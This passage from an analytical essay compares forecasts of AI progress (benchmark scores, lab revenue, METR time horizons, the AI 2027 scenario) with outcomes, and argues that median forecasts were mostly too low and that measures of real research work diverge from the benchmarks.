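| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
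| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark medians were almost exactly right, and only Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. Some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. The table compares outcomes with the median forecasts, so it shows how accurate the medians were but not whether anyone's 80% range was wide enough.

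A few RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible average score. The participants' written reasons suggest that they hadn't considered this limit. Capping the forecasts at 1.82 would have improved them without excluding any possible score.

The revenue forecasts were too low for two reasons. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants then multiplied the starting figure by two or three, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far short of the outcome.

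### What the 2026 panels expected

From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

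That conclusion is probably right, but the benchmark is a crude measure. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 62% for its underlying success rate. The problems also change over time, and the institute warned that scores on later sets might be lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

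By then, the record had passed only the public's median. But the record can only rise, and growth of just 10% in almost eight months would take it past the experts' median. Growth from 1.5 hours at the older pace of one doubling every seven months would give 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly what the median expert predicted. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have reasoned this way, but their medians matched the slower trend.

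METR's intervals are wide, so the outcome itself is uncertain, and METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A forecast of METR's next published number should therefore be wider than a forecast of the AI's true horizon. The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be an overestimate.

Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, compared his own and other people's forecasts with results up to October. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he says he predicted 6 hours for the 80% horizon, with a range of about 5 to 9, which is close to the four-month trend. He did worse on FrontierMath, where he expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

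Three of Todd's five outcomes were on course to fall within his intervals, and he forecast much too slow a pace for the other two. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of five outcomes about a quarter of the time. Todd blames his low forecasts partly on forecasting midway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

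Other people's forecasts were further off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet fully checked the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

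Scoring forecasts before their deadline overstates how often they were too low. If the question is the highest value by the end of 2026, a forecast can be shown to be too low as early as May, but it can't be shown to be too high until 31 December. Todd's median for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. The FrontierMath and revenue misses are large enough that this effect is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the panel's final scores will be better evidence than any count made in October.

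### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's estimate that events were moving at 75% of the scenario's speed came from a wider grading by the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, about 16 months after the scenario was published, the project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At that pace, events were two to five months behind the scenario.

The project thought the scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on the automation of coding, was very close. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its leading AI projects as predicted. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

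Nardo (2026), *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly didn't. Nardo argues that extending straight lines on charts worked well for capabilities but doesn't work for politics, which will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

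Even a perfect grade for a scenario would be weak evidence about whether its authors' probabilities were right. Suppose one forecaster thought there was an 80% chance that reality would be slower than the story, and another thought the chance was 55%. Both expected a slower reality, so if that happened, a reader who began with equal trust in the two would raise the first forecaster's share only from 50% to 59%. The result also wouldn't show how much slower either of them thought events could be, which is what their upper percentiles describe.

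The grade also covers only the part of *AI 2027* that was easier to predict. Most of the scenario's dramatic events result from AI speeding up AI research in 2027, and a scenario with steady growth throughout would have looked much the same up to August 2026.

Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario now depends on which measure the grader trusts. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had found that this kind of speed-up was running especially late, partly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

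### Nine minutes at Google

Panels were underestimating METR's time horizon, but other forecasters may have been inferring too much from it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared extrapolated horizons with records of AI's performance in daily work at two AI companies. He estimated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

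Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles every five points, gives 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours, which are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap comes from whose time the hours measure. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If the company records use the expert's time, as seems likely, this could explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

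Faulty assignments can also have a large effect at a high success rate. If 10% of tasks are impossible as a researcher has described them, the AI needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the shallow slope of 0.6 from METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, that cuts the 80% horizon to less than a third of its original length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

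The same slope puts the 50% horizon at ten times the 80% horizon, so an AI with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes on the same tasks. This fits OpenAI's report that its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

Naam's stronger claim is that the gap grew between June and October, which a fixed difference in units can't explain. Researchers may be giving AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate and hide some of the progress. Or companies may have trained AI mainly on work a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that such training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

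Differences between kinds of task can be even larger. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecast of "the time horizon" therefore has to specify the tasks, the success rate and whose working time counts.

Ideally, a forecast of research automation would predict success on a company's own research tasks. But OpenAI's monthly series covers less than a year, and the company revised its method in November. METR's series covers models released since 2019, so a practical compromise is to forecast METR's horizon and divide it by an estimate of the gap between METR's tasks and the company's. If the horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the gap by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7. That range is wider than METR's alone and has a different centre.

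### Too narrow or too low?

Benchmark results have missed the forecast ranges mainly on the high side. If the medians had been well placed and the ranges merely too narrow, the misses would have fallen on both sides. In Steinhardt's first round and the AI Digest survey together, seven of nine benchmark results were above the median forecast. With well-placed medians and independent questions, seven or more would be above it about 9% of the time. Results on the persuasion tournament's AI questions show the same pattern, but two of those questions cover MATH and MMLU again, so they add less evidence than the same number of new questions would.

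The main error in forecasts of benchmark scores therefore seems to have been medians that were too low, and many forecasters could have reduced it by giving more weight to the recent trend. The 2021 ranges were also too narrow. A forecaster who had doubled the MATH median to 25% and kept the same spread would still have been surprised by the actual score of 50.3%. For real research work, Naam's figures suggest that the choice of measure was the bigger problem. A wider range for METR's horizon would not have fixed that, because the horizon could land in the middle of the range while the company's own projects ran years behind.

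None of these results tests the long upper tails in forecasts of the Automated Coder. If the Automated Coder arrived in 2028, Lifland's December 2025 90th percentile of 2085 would have a pinball loss of 5.7 years, while a 90th percentile of 2040 would score better, with a loss of 1.2 years. But a single early arrival couldn't show that it had been unreasonable to give a one-in-ten chance to arrival after 2085.
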